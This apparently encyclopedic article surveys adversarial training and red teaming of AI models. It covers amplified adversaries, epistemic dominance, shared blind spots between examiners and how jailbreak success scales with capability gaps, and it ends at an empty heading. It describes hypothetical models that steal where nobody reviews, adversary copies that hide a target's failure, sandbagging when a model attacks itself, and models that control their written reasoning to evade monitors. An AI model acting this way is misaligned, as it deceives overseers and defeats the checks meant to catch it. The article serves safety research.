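# Adversarial training with an adversary more capable than the model under test, and its limits

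## How adversarial training and testing work

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable. One system searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and developers then train the model on those inputs. The search without the retraining is called adversarial testing or red teaming. Researchers first used adversarial training on image classifiers around 2014, and companies that build large language models now apply it to their products.

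The *target* is the model under test. The *adversary* searches for inputs on which the target fails, and the *judge* decides whether a given response counts as a failure. Each of these two roles can be filled by a person, program or model. The adversary's *brief* consists of the goals, kinds of input and kinds of failure that it is instructed or rewarded to look for. Its *threat model* is the set of stated limits on what it may see, change and attempt.

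Companies plan much of a red-teaming campaign before testing begins. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI chooses the areas to test, the outside experts to test them, and the version of the model they receive, with or without its safeguards. Testers follow open-ended instructions in some campaigns and work on preset subject areas and threat models in others.

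### One pass through the loop

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a small experiment that shows the whole procedure on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued three-sentence story excerpts with one more sentence, and a separate classifier had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury. The classifier was the model under test, and it failed whenever it passed such a continuation as safe.

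Hired contractors played the adversary. A contractor typed an excerpt and a continuation into a web page, which ran the target and displayed its score. The contractor could submit the text if it scored below 0.05 and the contractor still thought it described an injury. Human labellers then acted as the judge. The researchers trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far and repeated the process, using a different kind of attack each time. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful examples. In the third, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and listed replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the score. That tool is a modest example of amplification, which means giving an adversary extra resources so that it can do more.

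A test ends once the judge has ruled, and it measures a model that stays fixed. In adversarial training, the researchers go on to retrain the model, so the earlier measurements no longer describe it. They need new attacks to find out whether it has improved, because it may have learned little beyond the particular examples it was trained on. Researchers often use the same adversary for both training and testing. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI uses both to write training attacks and to measure the result.

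### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the loop its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a picture, and $y$ is its correct label. Pairs $(x, y)$ come from $D$, the distribution of ordinary examples. The loss $L$ increases as the answer of a model with parameters $\theta$ gets worse. The adversary adds to $x$ the change $\delta$ from the allowed set $S$ that maximises the loss. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to minimise this maximum loss, averaged over the examples.

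The set $S$ formally defines the threat model. For images, Mądry and colleagues let the adversary change every pixel by up to a small fixed amount. With a language model, there is often no original input to alter, so the adversary writes the whole input, or the part the threat model allows it to control, and the loss is computed from the judge's verdict.

If the inner maximum is small enough for every example, then by definition no allowed attack can work. This guarantee makes the formula attractive, but it covers only the changes in $S$ and requires finding the true maximum. If an adversary reaches a loss of 3, the maximum is at least 3 but could be higher. A target trained against a weak search therefore minimises the loss that the search found instead of the true maximum.

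Before Mądry and colleagues' work, researchers had trained networks against an attack that takes a single step in the most damaging direction, but slightly more elaborate attacks still defeated those networks. Mądry and colleagues therefore used a search of many small steps. To check it, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the losses it reached were similar. They took this as evidence that no other attack based on the gradient of the loss would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) advises that training against stronger attacks produces a more resilient model, but usually reduces accuracy on ordinary data and always requires more computing.

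### Average case and worst case

Suppose an assistant fails on one request in 100,000, so its average-case accuracy is 99.999%. A tester who tries 1,000 random requests has about a 99% chance of seeing no failures. If the failures all come from one odd phrasing, anyone who knows that phrasing can make the assistant fail every time, so its worst-case error rate is 100%. At a million requests a day, the assistant would also fail about ten times daily with nobody attacking it.

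Random testing is a slow way to find such failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that showing with confidence that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$ takes at least $1/\epsilon$ trials. A car maker that wants to show fewer than one crash per 100 million miles has to drive at least 100 million miles. In their experiment, they tested a controller that had learned to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and they counted a fall as a failure. Random starting poses produced one fall in about 110,000 episodes, while an adversary found one in about 33. The adversary had learned to predict falls from the records of earlier versions of the controller, which fell more often, and it ran only the poses with the highest predicted risk. Uesato and colleagues accept that this method would not suffice if the finished controller's failures looked nothing like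 those of the earlier versions.

Because the adversary chooses the poses, finding a fall in 33 episodes does not mean that the body falls once in every 33. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues weighted each chosen pose by how likely it was to arise at random. Without a correction like this, an adversary's results show that a failure exists but not how often users will encounter it.

The two measures can give very different results, as the injury classifier shows. On ordinary test data, it missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations both before adversarial training and after all three rounds. But contractors with the word-replacement tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure in the final classifier, compared with 13 minutes for the original. The training therefore made the classifier about twice as hard to break, but a determined person could still break it in under half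 an hour.

### Which failures count

An adversary that can ask anything will always find some question that the target gets wrong. Researchers who hope for worst-case guarantees therefore narrow the class of failures they want to exclude by separating honest mistakes from malign failures. In an honest mistake, the target meets a situation it cannot handle and responds badly, as when a bookkeeping model misreads a foreign date and pays a bill late. In a malign failure, the target remains competent and uses its intelligence to do something harmful. For example, the bookkeeping model might work out what size of payment nobody checks, then move money out in payments of that size.

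The line between an honest mistake and deliberate misbehavior is not always sharp. A system might guess slightly wrong about what its user wants and then search very hard for the plan that best fits the guess. The consequences may look deliberate even though the error was honest.

The essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes its notion of "acceptable" behaviour from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The notion has to meet two conditions. A model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average should be good enough, and requiring acceptability should not make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable under this definition, and so is doing nothing of interest. This leniency gives the project a chance of succeeding, because the model never has to be right about everything.

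According to the essay, rewarding acceptable behaviour during ordinary training gives only average-case assurance, and only for inputs like those in training. Adding an adversary that searches for unacceptable behaviour, and penalising the target whenever the adversary finds it, is meant to address these limits. The experiments described so far give only indirect evidence about whether this works, because the mistakes they studied (a misread picture, a fall and a missed injury) were not malign. Separate evidence is needed on whether a method that reduces such mistakes also reduces malign failures.

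### Attack success rates

Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which the adversary succeeds at least once. The second can be much higher than the first. If each attempt has probability $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

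The figure of 392 comes from a study that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The study had reported an 89% success rate for one method of getting a chatbot to break its rules and 31% for a rival, but the first method had 392 responses per request to choose from and the rival had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also showed that a high rate can require little skill. They gave the chatbot Llama 2 7B a set of unaltered requests, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies more random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. Wallace and colleagues likewise count a test case as a success if any attack on it works, so their rates also depend on how many tries the adversary gets.

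The judge's errors distort the rate as well. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge's errors fall differently on the two, one target comes out at 46% and the other at 60%.

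### From altered pictures to language models

The history starts with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that changes a person would hardly notice could make an image-recognition network misclassify a picture. The same change often made a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the picture too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to compute such changes quickly enough to train on the altered images. Without this adversarial training, a network for reading handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the altered images. With it, a network of the same kind misread 17.9%, though it was still highly confident when it was wrong.

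Limiting attacks to small pixel changes simplifies the mathematics, but real attackers need not respect the limit, and a network that withstands such changes may still fail when someone rotates the picture slightly. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without the limit. Attackers could submit any image, as long as a panel of people agreed unanimously that it showed a bird or that it showed a bicycle. The model under attack could decline to answer, but it lost if it made one confident error. Without the limit, an attack no longer had to be close to a correctly labelled original, so people had to judge every one.

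Researchers then began using language models as adversaries. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one copy of the language model Gopher to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model, and a smaller classifier to detect offensive replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Training the adversary with a reward for offensive replies raised the rate above 40%, but most of its questions then exploited the same weakness, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The researchers also warned that the classifier could miss whole kinds of harmful reply.

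Current systems no longer train on a fixed set of attacks, because a model trained that way remains vulnerable to attackers who change their approach. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes training the adversary and target together so that each adapts to the other, and reports that the variety of attacks tends to collapse here too. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds the judge as a third model in training.

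More computing power and better training have made adversaries far stronger than the one Perez and colleagues built. It is still unclear how capable an adversary must be, compared with the target, for its search to come close to the worst case, and what it will miss no matter how capable it is.

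## What makes an adversary more capable than its target

An adversary can be more capable than its target in some respects and less capable in others. To catch the bookkeeping model that steals in payments of a size nobody checks, an adversary needs enough general ability to follow the accounts and enough skill at attacking to invent a company whose records give the target an opening to steal. Information about the target also helps. If the adversary can read the target's notes and finds a list of review thresholds, it can use them to choose which payments to offer. Finally, the adversary or the judge must be able to recognise a failure, because a ledger with a theft in it may look ordinary.

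Two of the experiments already described show that an adversary can succeed without greater general ability than its target. The adversary that Uesato and colleagues used could not have kept a humanoid standing, but records of earlier falls were enough for it to succeed. Perez and colleagues built their adversary and their chatbot on the same model, so the two had equal general ability. The adversary's large gain came only from training in attacking. A capability gap measured on a general benchmark reflects only general ability, so it would miss both of these advantages.

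### Why developers have to build the adversary

A developer can test a small or old model with a stronger one, but it has no stronger model of its own to test its most capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model released in September 2026, describes that model as the company's most capable. A rival might have a stronger model, but nothing stronger exists to test the strongest model in the world. Human testers cannot make up for this indefinitely either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that supervising a system becomes harder as its lead over the supervisor grows, especially at machine speed and scale. Its plan therefore uses AI for part of the supervision.

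Christiano proposes using amplification to keep the adversary more capable than the target. Evan Hubinger, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), writes $\text{Amp}(M)$ for the simplest version, in which a human $H$ answers a question with access to a model $M$. To answer whether the bookkeeping model would ever steal, $H$ might ask $M$ which records the bookkeeping model sees, which payments nobody reviews, and what the bookkeeping model does with those payments. $H$ then combines the answers, so no single call to $M$ has to answer the whole question. $M$ can also stand in for $H$ some of the time, for instance where it is confident.

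$\text{Amp}(M)$ can act as the adversary, when asked for a situation in which $M$ would behave unacceptably, and as the judge, when asked whether $M$'s behaviour there is unacceptable. Hubinger builds a training penalty for $M$ from these answers. Developers also build amplified adversaries that don't include a human, using various combinations of resources.

### Ways to gain an advantage

**A larger or newer model** has more general ability, which tends to help with everything else. It is expensive to train and available only when the target is below the frontier. Safety training can also make it refuse to write attacks, because requests for them closely resemble the harmful requests that companies train their models to refuse. Developers can avoid this by using a "helpful-only" version, Anthropic's term for versions of its models without safeguards.

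More attempts raise the chance of at least one success, so even a weak adversary can benefit from repeated sampling. But repetition doesn't help if the adversary has no chance of producing the right kind of input. Longer reasoning can help, because the adversary can study a failed attack before it writes the next one. Both methods become more expensive as they use more computing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent, developed for testing Claude 4, that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

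**Many copies** of a model can divide the work, with one reading the target's records, another writing inputs and a third checking the results. This saves time, but the developer has to pay for and coordinate the copies. Because they have the same weights, the copies add labour but no knowledge, and they tend to overlook the same things.

**Human help** is useful to the extent that people make different mistakes from models. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), combining the two beats using either alone only if their errors differ and there is some way to exploit the difference. Finding a way can be difficult. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives the example of CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in other models' work. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. A person who cannot tell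 when the model is wrong will sometimes overrule it when it is right. AI systems can also produce more output than people can realistically review, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot yet scheme against their developers.

**Seeing the target's internals** can greatly reduce the training an adversary needs. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to play simulated football against 20 fixed opponents. Some adversaries saw only the pitch, while others also saw activations from the layer of the opponent's network that determines its next move. The adversaries with this access did as well after 5 million training steps as the others did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. The networks were small and the game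 is very different from language, but the adversaries differed in little else, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra information well. Casper and colleagues add that the method favours the defence, because a developer usually has this access and an outside attacker usually does not.

An adversary can also have privileged access without looking inside the network. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of a testing method used at Anthropic, the adversary can write the target's standing instructions, invent the results of the target's tools, write the start of the target's replies, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. Shah and colleagues propose giving red teams full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards' thresholds, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might make.

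The target's written reasoning is the easiest part of its inner workings to read, but perhaps the least dependable. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the models most able to control what they write in their extended thinking, the reasoning that comes before an answer. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

**Specialised training** rewards a model for successful attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way. The training improves attacking skill directly, so the adversary doesn't need to be a generally stronger model. It requires computing power and a reliable judge to supply the reward, and the adversary improves only at what the reward covers. The result can be narrow, as with the adversary that Perez and colleagues trained, which put the word "invisible" into most of its questions.

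### Knowing everything the target knows

An adversary with all these advantages may still lack information that the target has. If the bookkeeping model has found a gap in the company's audits, it could exploit that gap in ways that a larger and better-trained adversary never tests. Christiano's condition for ruling this out is epistemic dominance. Roughly, an amplified system dominates a model if an observer who heard the beliefs of both would always adopt the amplified system's.

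To make this exact, let $\mathbb{E}^1[X]$ be the amplified system's estimate of some quantity $X$, let $\mathbb{E}^2[X]$ be the target's estimate, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the observer's own expectations. Dominance requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\right]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of estimates. Suppose $X$ is 1 if nobody will review a certain payment and 0 if somebody will. The amplified system puts the chance of no review at 60% and the target puts it at 99%. Under dominance, an observer who learns both figures answers 60%. If the observer would lean towards 99%, on the suspicion that the target has spotted something, the condition fails, and the target may have a safe way to steal that the adversary has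 missed.

Christiano defines dominance by what an observer would trust. Requiring the amplified system to be more accurate about everything would be simpler, but no system could meet that standard, because even good evidence sometimes leads to a wrong conclusion. For example, someone who sees a friend's car in the drive will reasonably conclude that the friend is at home, and will occasionally be wrong. Because dominance depends on what the observer would trust, two people with different knowledge may disagree about whether it holds.

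The definition is demanding because beliefs count even if the target never states them. Christiano includes any belief that one could reasonably infer from the target's behaviour, as one might infer from a chess program's moves that it expects black to win. Training keeps whatever works, including rules of thumb that nobody has put into words. A copy of the target may act on such a rule without being able to report it, so asking more copies would not reveal the rule.

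Hubinger requires dominance only on the questions that matter for oversight. Most of these are about the target's workings, such as what would make it change its behaviour, so the adversary has to know more about the target than the target knows about itself. This is why Hubinger regards tools for reading a network's internals as the core of the problem. Dominance is also a condition on what a system predicts and doesn't describe how to build one, so developers have no direct way to check whether their system meets it.

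### When the adversary comes from the target

$\text{Amp}(M)$ contains $M$, so if $M$ has a hidden aim, the system that examines it may have the same aim. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. $\text{Amp}(M)$ must be able to detect $M$'s misbehaviour and must not misbehave itself. A copy of the bookkeeping model, playing the adversary, might work out which ledger would expose the theft and then submit a different one. The developer would see what looked like a diligent search that found nothing wrong.

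Hubinger's answer relies partly on people, who should be part of the amplified system at least in the early stages. It also relies on the method only having to work for models that training produces. A procedure that could not catch a thoroughly deceptive model would be good enough if it always stopped training before such a model appeared.

That suggests using an older, trusted version as the examiner. The versions are numbered $M_0, M_1, M_2$ and so on. Let $r$ be the smallest number of training steps after which a new version could fool $\text{Amp}(M_0)$. If $r$ is 9, the developers train for eight steps and have $\text{Amp}(M_0)$ examine version 8. If version 8 misbehaves, they examine version 4, then version 2 or 6, halving the range each time. Three such checks find the version where the misbehaviour began, provided it persisted once it appeared. The developers then retrain from the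 version before it.

The scheme depends on having a trustworthy $M_0$ and on knowing $r$, which there is no established way to measure. The older version is less capable, so amplification must make up for everything the model has learned since, and the faster the model improves, the smaller $r$ becomes. A trusted old model also gives less protection if a newer one wrote the program that runs it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns of a circular dependence when AI systems contribute to the monitors, evaluators and logs that will later oversee AI.

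Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) by Mythos 5.1. This is mildly reassuring, but a monitor might miss sandbagging by a model that can control its written reasoning. Developers can test an adversary on failures they have planted. In one such test, from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent succeeded in 42% of runs at uncovering a goal that a model had been trained to keep secret. These tests show what an adversary can find when it tries, but they would not expose one that could tell planted failures from real ones and held back only on the real ones.

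### Shared blind spots

An adversary with no hidden aim can still miss what its target misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this in the simple case of two models judging the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

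$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that would arise by chance, and the rest comes from the correlation. Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, and 4.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36.

Models' mistakes seem to be growing more correlated as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, beyond the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. Nine models also graded other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy.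 For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. They also could not show that similarity causes the generosity, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

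*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique, objects that Anthropic's evaluators came largely from the target's own model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Taking the adversary or judge from another family is an obvious remedy, but it may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shares for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

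The formula shows that a more accurate judge from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family. For the two models with 10% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.9%.

Adding copies of an examiner helps only up to a limit if their errors are correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, calculate that $n$ examiners whose errors have correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are equivalent to 1.8 independent examiners, a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number is equivalent to more than two.

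That calculation suits judges whose verdicts are averaged. In a search for failures, one success is enough, and Ghanem and Al-Bander have a model for this case too. Let $\gamma$ be the chance that something the examiners share, such as their training data, makes them all miss a fault. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability $q$. The chance that the fault escapes $k$ examiners is then

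$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)q^k$$

If $\gamma$ is 5% and $q$ is 50%, a single examiner misses the fault 52.5% of the time, ten miss it 5.1% of the time, and a thousand still miss it 5% of the time. Adding copies therefore greatly reduces misses due to chance but doesn't help with a blind spot they all share. This value of $\gamma$ is invented, and measuring it for a real model would require knowing about the faults that everyone missed.

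Even examiners with nothing in common may fail on the same problems, because some problems are hard for everybody. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

### The target as critic and as attacker

The studies of shared errors had models judge claims and answers, whereas *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model attacks itself. Automated attacks usually proceed in rounds, in which a critic diagnoses why the last attack failed and a proposer writes the next one. Kang and colleagues assigned each role either to the target itself, continuing in the session where it had just resisted the attack, or to the same model in a fresh session. Because the same model filled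 every role, general ability could not explain any differences in the results.

The targets were agents, meaning models that act through software tools, working in simulated telecom, office workflow, customer-management and coding systems. In direct attacks, the adversary gave the agent a malicious instruction. In indirect attacks, it hid text in a resource the agent would read during an innocent task. The judge was a program that inspected the state of the simulated system afterwards, so an attack counted only if it had achieved the harmful goal. The attack success rates below are shares of tasks.

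| Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the next attack | All tasks | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target was the better critic because it still had everything behind its decision: its instructions, its tool results and, where the software exposed it, its reasoning. A separate critic had only what the testing software passed on. When Kang and colleagues removed the reasoning from the target's session before asking for a diagnosis, the success rate fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.7, for example, it fell from 42% to 25% on direct attacks.

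Performance fell 17 points when the target also did the proposer's job. Much of the drop came from open refusals, which rose from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks. With GPT-5.1 running in the agent software OpenClaw, refusals rose from almost none to 84%. But refusal cannot explain the whole drop. In OpenAI's own agent software, the same model refused only 3.6% of the time, yet its success rate on direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. It wrote attacks that did not use its own diagnosis. Kang and colleagues call this pattern consistent with sandbagging, but add that behaviour alone does not reveal a motive.

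The target's advantage as a critic looks more robust than its weakness as a proposer. In a smaller follow-up with GPT-5.5, letting the target do the diagnosis raised the success rate by 5 to 11 points in all four settings. Letting it write the attacks too lowered the rate by 2 to 11 points, a much smaller drop than in the main experiment. In three of the four settings, the target working alone did better than two separate sessions, reversing the order in the main experiment. The paper does not yet give the number of tasks or attempts allowed, so it is hard to know how much of this is noise.

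The results are encouraging for amplification with copies of the target, but not for simply asking a model to attack itself. A copy in a fresh session, with no greater general ability than the target, broke it on most tasks once it had the target's diagnosis of why an attack had failed. Moving the same model to another session changed its skill at attacking, so a low success rate may reflect an unwilling adversary rather than a robust target. The benchmark also supplied the harmful goals, so the copies did not have to decide what to look for. The best arrangement relied on the target to give a truthful diagnosis, and a target with a malign failure to protect could use its diagnosis to steer the attacker away from that failure.

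## The argument that the adversary must match or exceed the target

The case for a very capable adversary goes back to Christiano's 2018 argument about how to stop a model from failing catastrophically on rare inputs. He considered three methods: adversarial training, formal verification (proving that no input leads to bad behaviour) and transparency (studying how a model works internally to produce its outputs). He thought all three were much more likely to work with an overseer significantly smarter than the model, and hoped that amplification would provide one.

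Christiano's overseer has to recognise a malign failure on seeing it, which is the judge's job. An adversary has to come up with the input that causes the failure, which may be harder. The argument that this takes an adversary at least as capable as the target has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The failures that matter may occur only on rare inputs.
2. In a capable target, these failures can depend on distinctions that only a comparably capable reader draws, including whether a situation is real.
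3. To produce such an input, the adversary must draw those distinctions too.
4. So a weaker adversary will miss the failures.

Suppose the bookkeeping model steals only when it is confident that a company is real and that nobody will review the payment. A weaker adversary invents a company, but gives one supplier a tax number in the wrong format for its country. The target detects the error, infers that the company is fictitious and pays every bill correctly. The adversary doesn't identify its mistake, and the tester records a pass.

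If the argument is sound, an adversary must be at least as capable as the target to find such failures, but that capability doesn't guarantee it will find them.

### Rare failures can be easy to find

Some failures occur only on rare inputs. Developers test models before release and train away the failures they find, so those that remain tend to be ones that ordinary testing rarely triggers. A malign target that misbehaved only when it expected to get away with it might also fail rarely, because good opportunities may be scarce.

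But a failure can be rare in ordinary use and still easy to find. Few customers send a chatbot a jailbreak (a message designed to make a model break its rules), yet attackers produce them easily. *AMT-X* (2026) describes an automated attacker that works on its target over several turns of conversation. The attacker succeeded in at least 41 of 42 cases in every run, with the cases pairing six models with seven kinds of threat. If only answers that someone could fully act on are counted, it succeeded in 28 to 33 cases. With so few cases per model, these results are weak evidence of which model is safest, but they show that finding a rare failure may take only hostile intent and some persistence.

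The value of extra strength also depends on how quickly the remaining failures become harder to find. Christiano considers a case in which finding the $N$th failure would take $2^N$ seconds. In a year, an adversary would reach the 24th failure, and one a thousand times faster would reach only the 34th. The world contains far more situations than any training procedure can produce, so the model would eventually meet failures that neither adversary had found. The doubling is only an illustration, but if it is roughly right, even an adversary with a very large advantage would find few additional failures.

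### Does the failure depend on a fine distinction?

Christiano also gives a reason to expect malign failures to draw on a target's best abilities. A malign failure takes intelligence, and training makes a model intelligent only at things it does during training. A model that fails this way must therefore be using abilities it also uses in its ordinary work. The bookkeeping model learns to tell genuine invoices from forged ones because its job requires it, and it could use the same skill to decide whether an opportunity to steal is genuine. Current models can sometimes recognise a test, and a more capable model could make finer distinctions.

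Training could produce a model that can draw fine distinctions but still misbehaves whenever it sees a particular word or date. A much less capable adversary could come across that word or date. The premise about fine distinctions is most plausible for a target that chooses when to misbehave, because such a target has a reason to use its best judgement, and much less plausible for a weakness that training left by accident. A developer doesn't know before testing which kind of problem a model has, so a weaker adversary is worth running because it might find a crude trigger, but it isn't sufficient.

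### Producing an input without understanding it

An adversary that invents a whole ledger has to get every detail right, because the target needs to spot only one mistake. If the target checks 20 details and the adversary gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the ledger passes only about 36% of the time. An adversary that only matches the target may therefore still make a mistake that the target catches, which is a reason to want one that exceeds it.

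However, an adversary can sometimes produce a convincing input without understanding what makes it convincing, by copying a real one. For example, developers could give the bookkeeping model a real company's records. But a test with live payments could lead to a real theft, and disconnecting the payments would make the situation partly artificial again. The developers would also need to find a company whose controls had the gap the test requires.

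An adversary can also use feedback in place of understanding the target. The contractors who attacked the injury classifier could see its score change as they changed words, so they didn't need to know why a particular word mattered. This works when the adversary can tell whether a failed attempt came close. The bookkeeping model pays every bill correctly until it predicts that it can steal safely, so it behaves the same after a near miss as after a hopeless attempt. An adversary that sees only the payments can't tell which of its ledgers to improve.

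Access to the target's internals might provide the missing signal, or the target's explanation of why an attack failed might. Such explanations raised attack success rates in experiments by Kang and colleagues, who caution that their results may not carry over to other safety policies or agent designs. A target that is concealing something could also give a false explanation. The premise that an adversary must be able to make the same distinctions as the target is therefore strongest when the adversary has to invent the situation and gets no informative feedback.

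### Measuring the effect of a capability gap

Researchers can test fairly directly whether weaker adversaries find fewer failures. Panfilov and colleagues did this in 2025 with more than 500 attacker-target pairs of language models. The attackers used four methods that imitate how human testers talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. They tried to elicit the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with up to 25 tries at each. The success rate is the share of these behaviours that an attacker elicited.

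Panfilov and colleagues measured general ability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target's ability exceeded the attacker's. To describe the relationship, they converted accuracies and success rates to logits:

$$\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit is zero at 50% and changes more and more quickly near 0% and 100%. If $a$ is the attacker's accuracy on the test and $t$ is the target's, the capability gap $g$ is

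$$g=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)$$

The attack success rate $s$ then approximately follows a straight line in logits:

$$\operatorname{logit}(s)=1.73\,g-0.79$$

The slope and intercept are medians from the fitted results. When the two models are equally capable, $g$ is zero and $\operatorname{logit}(s)$ is −0.79, so the success rate is about 31%.

For an attacker that scores 0.898 and a target that scores 0.95, the logits are 2.18 and 2.94, so the gap is −0.77. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives a logit of −2.12, which corresponds to a success rate of about 11%. A gap of about five percentage points on the test therefore cuts the forecast success rate by almost two-thirds compared with equal scores.

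By the same formula, an attacker needs a lead of about 0.46 logits to succeed half the time. Against a target that scores 80%, this means scoring about 86%, or about 97% to succeed on 95% of the behaviours. On this curve, the attacker's chances rise steadily with its lead, with no sudden threshold, and even a large lead leaves some failures unfound.

### The forecast for human testers

The figure of 0.898 in the example represents a human tester. It is a common estimate of expert accuracy on MMLU, the easier test from which MMLU-Pro was developed. If human ability stays at that level while models improve, the formula gives these forecasts:

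| Target's accuracy | Forecast success rate for a human tester |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

The figures at the bottom of the table are the least reliable because the logit is very sensitive to small changes in accuracy near 100%. Going from 97% to 98% raises the logit slightly more than going from 50% to 60%. A few errors in the test's answer key could therefore noticeably change the forecast for a very capable target.

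The forecast also allows only 25 tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, 250 tries would raise the human tester's success rate against the 95% target from 11% to about 68%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because some behaviours are much harder to elicit and repetition helps less with those. Even so, a professional team working for weeks may do considerably better than the table suggests. Its members can also use models, and the formula's fixed score for human ability would then no longer describe the adversary.

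A multiple-choice test is an indirect measure of skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with high scores on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro. This makes sense for attacks that rely on persuasion, and suggests that unusually persuasive people could outperform a forecast based on overall accuracy.

### Targets that do not fit the curve

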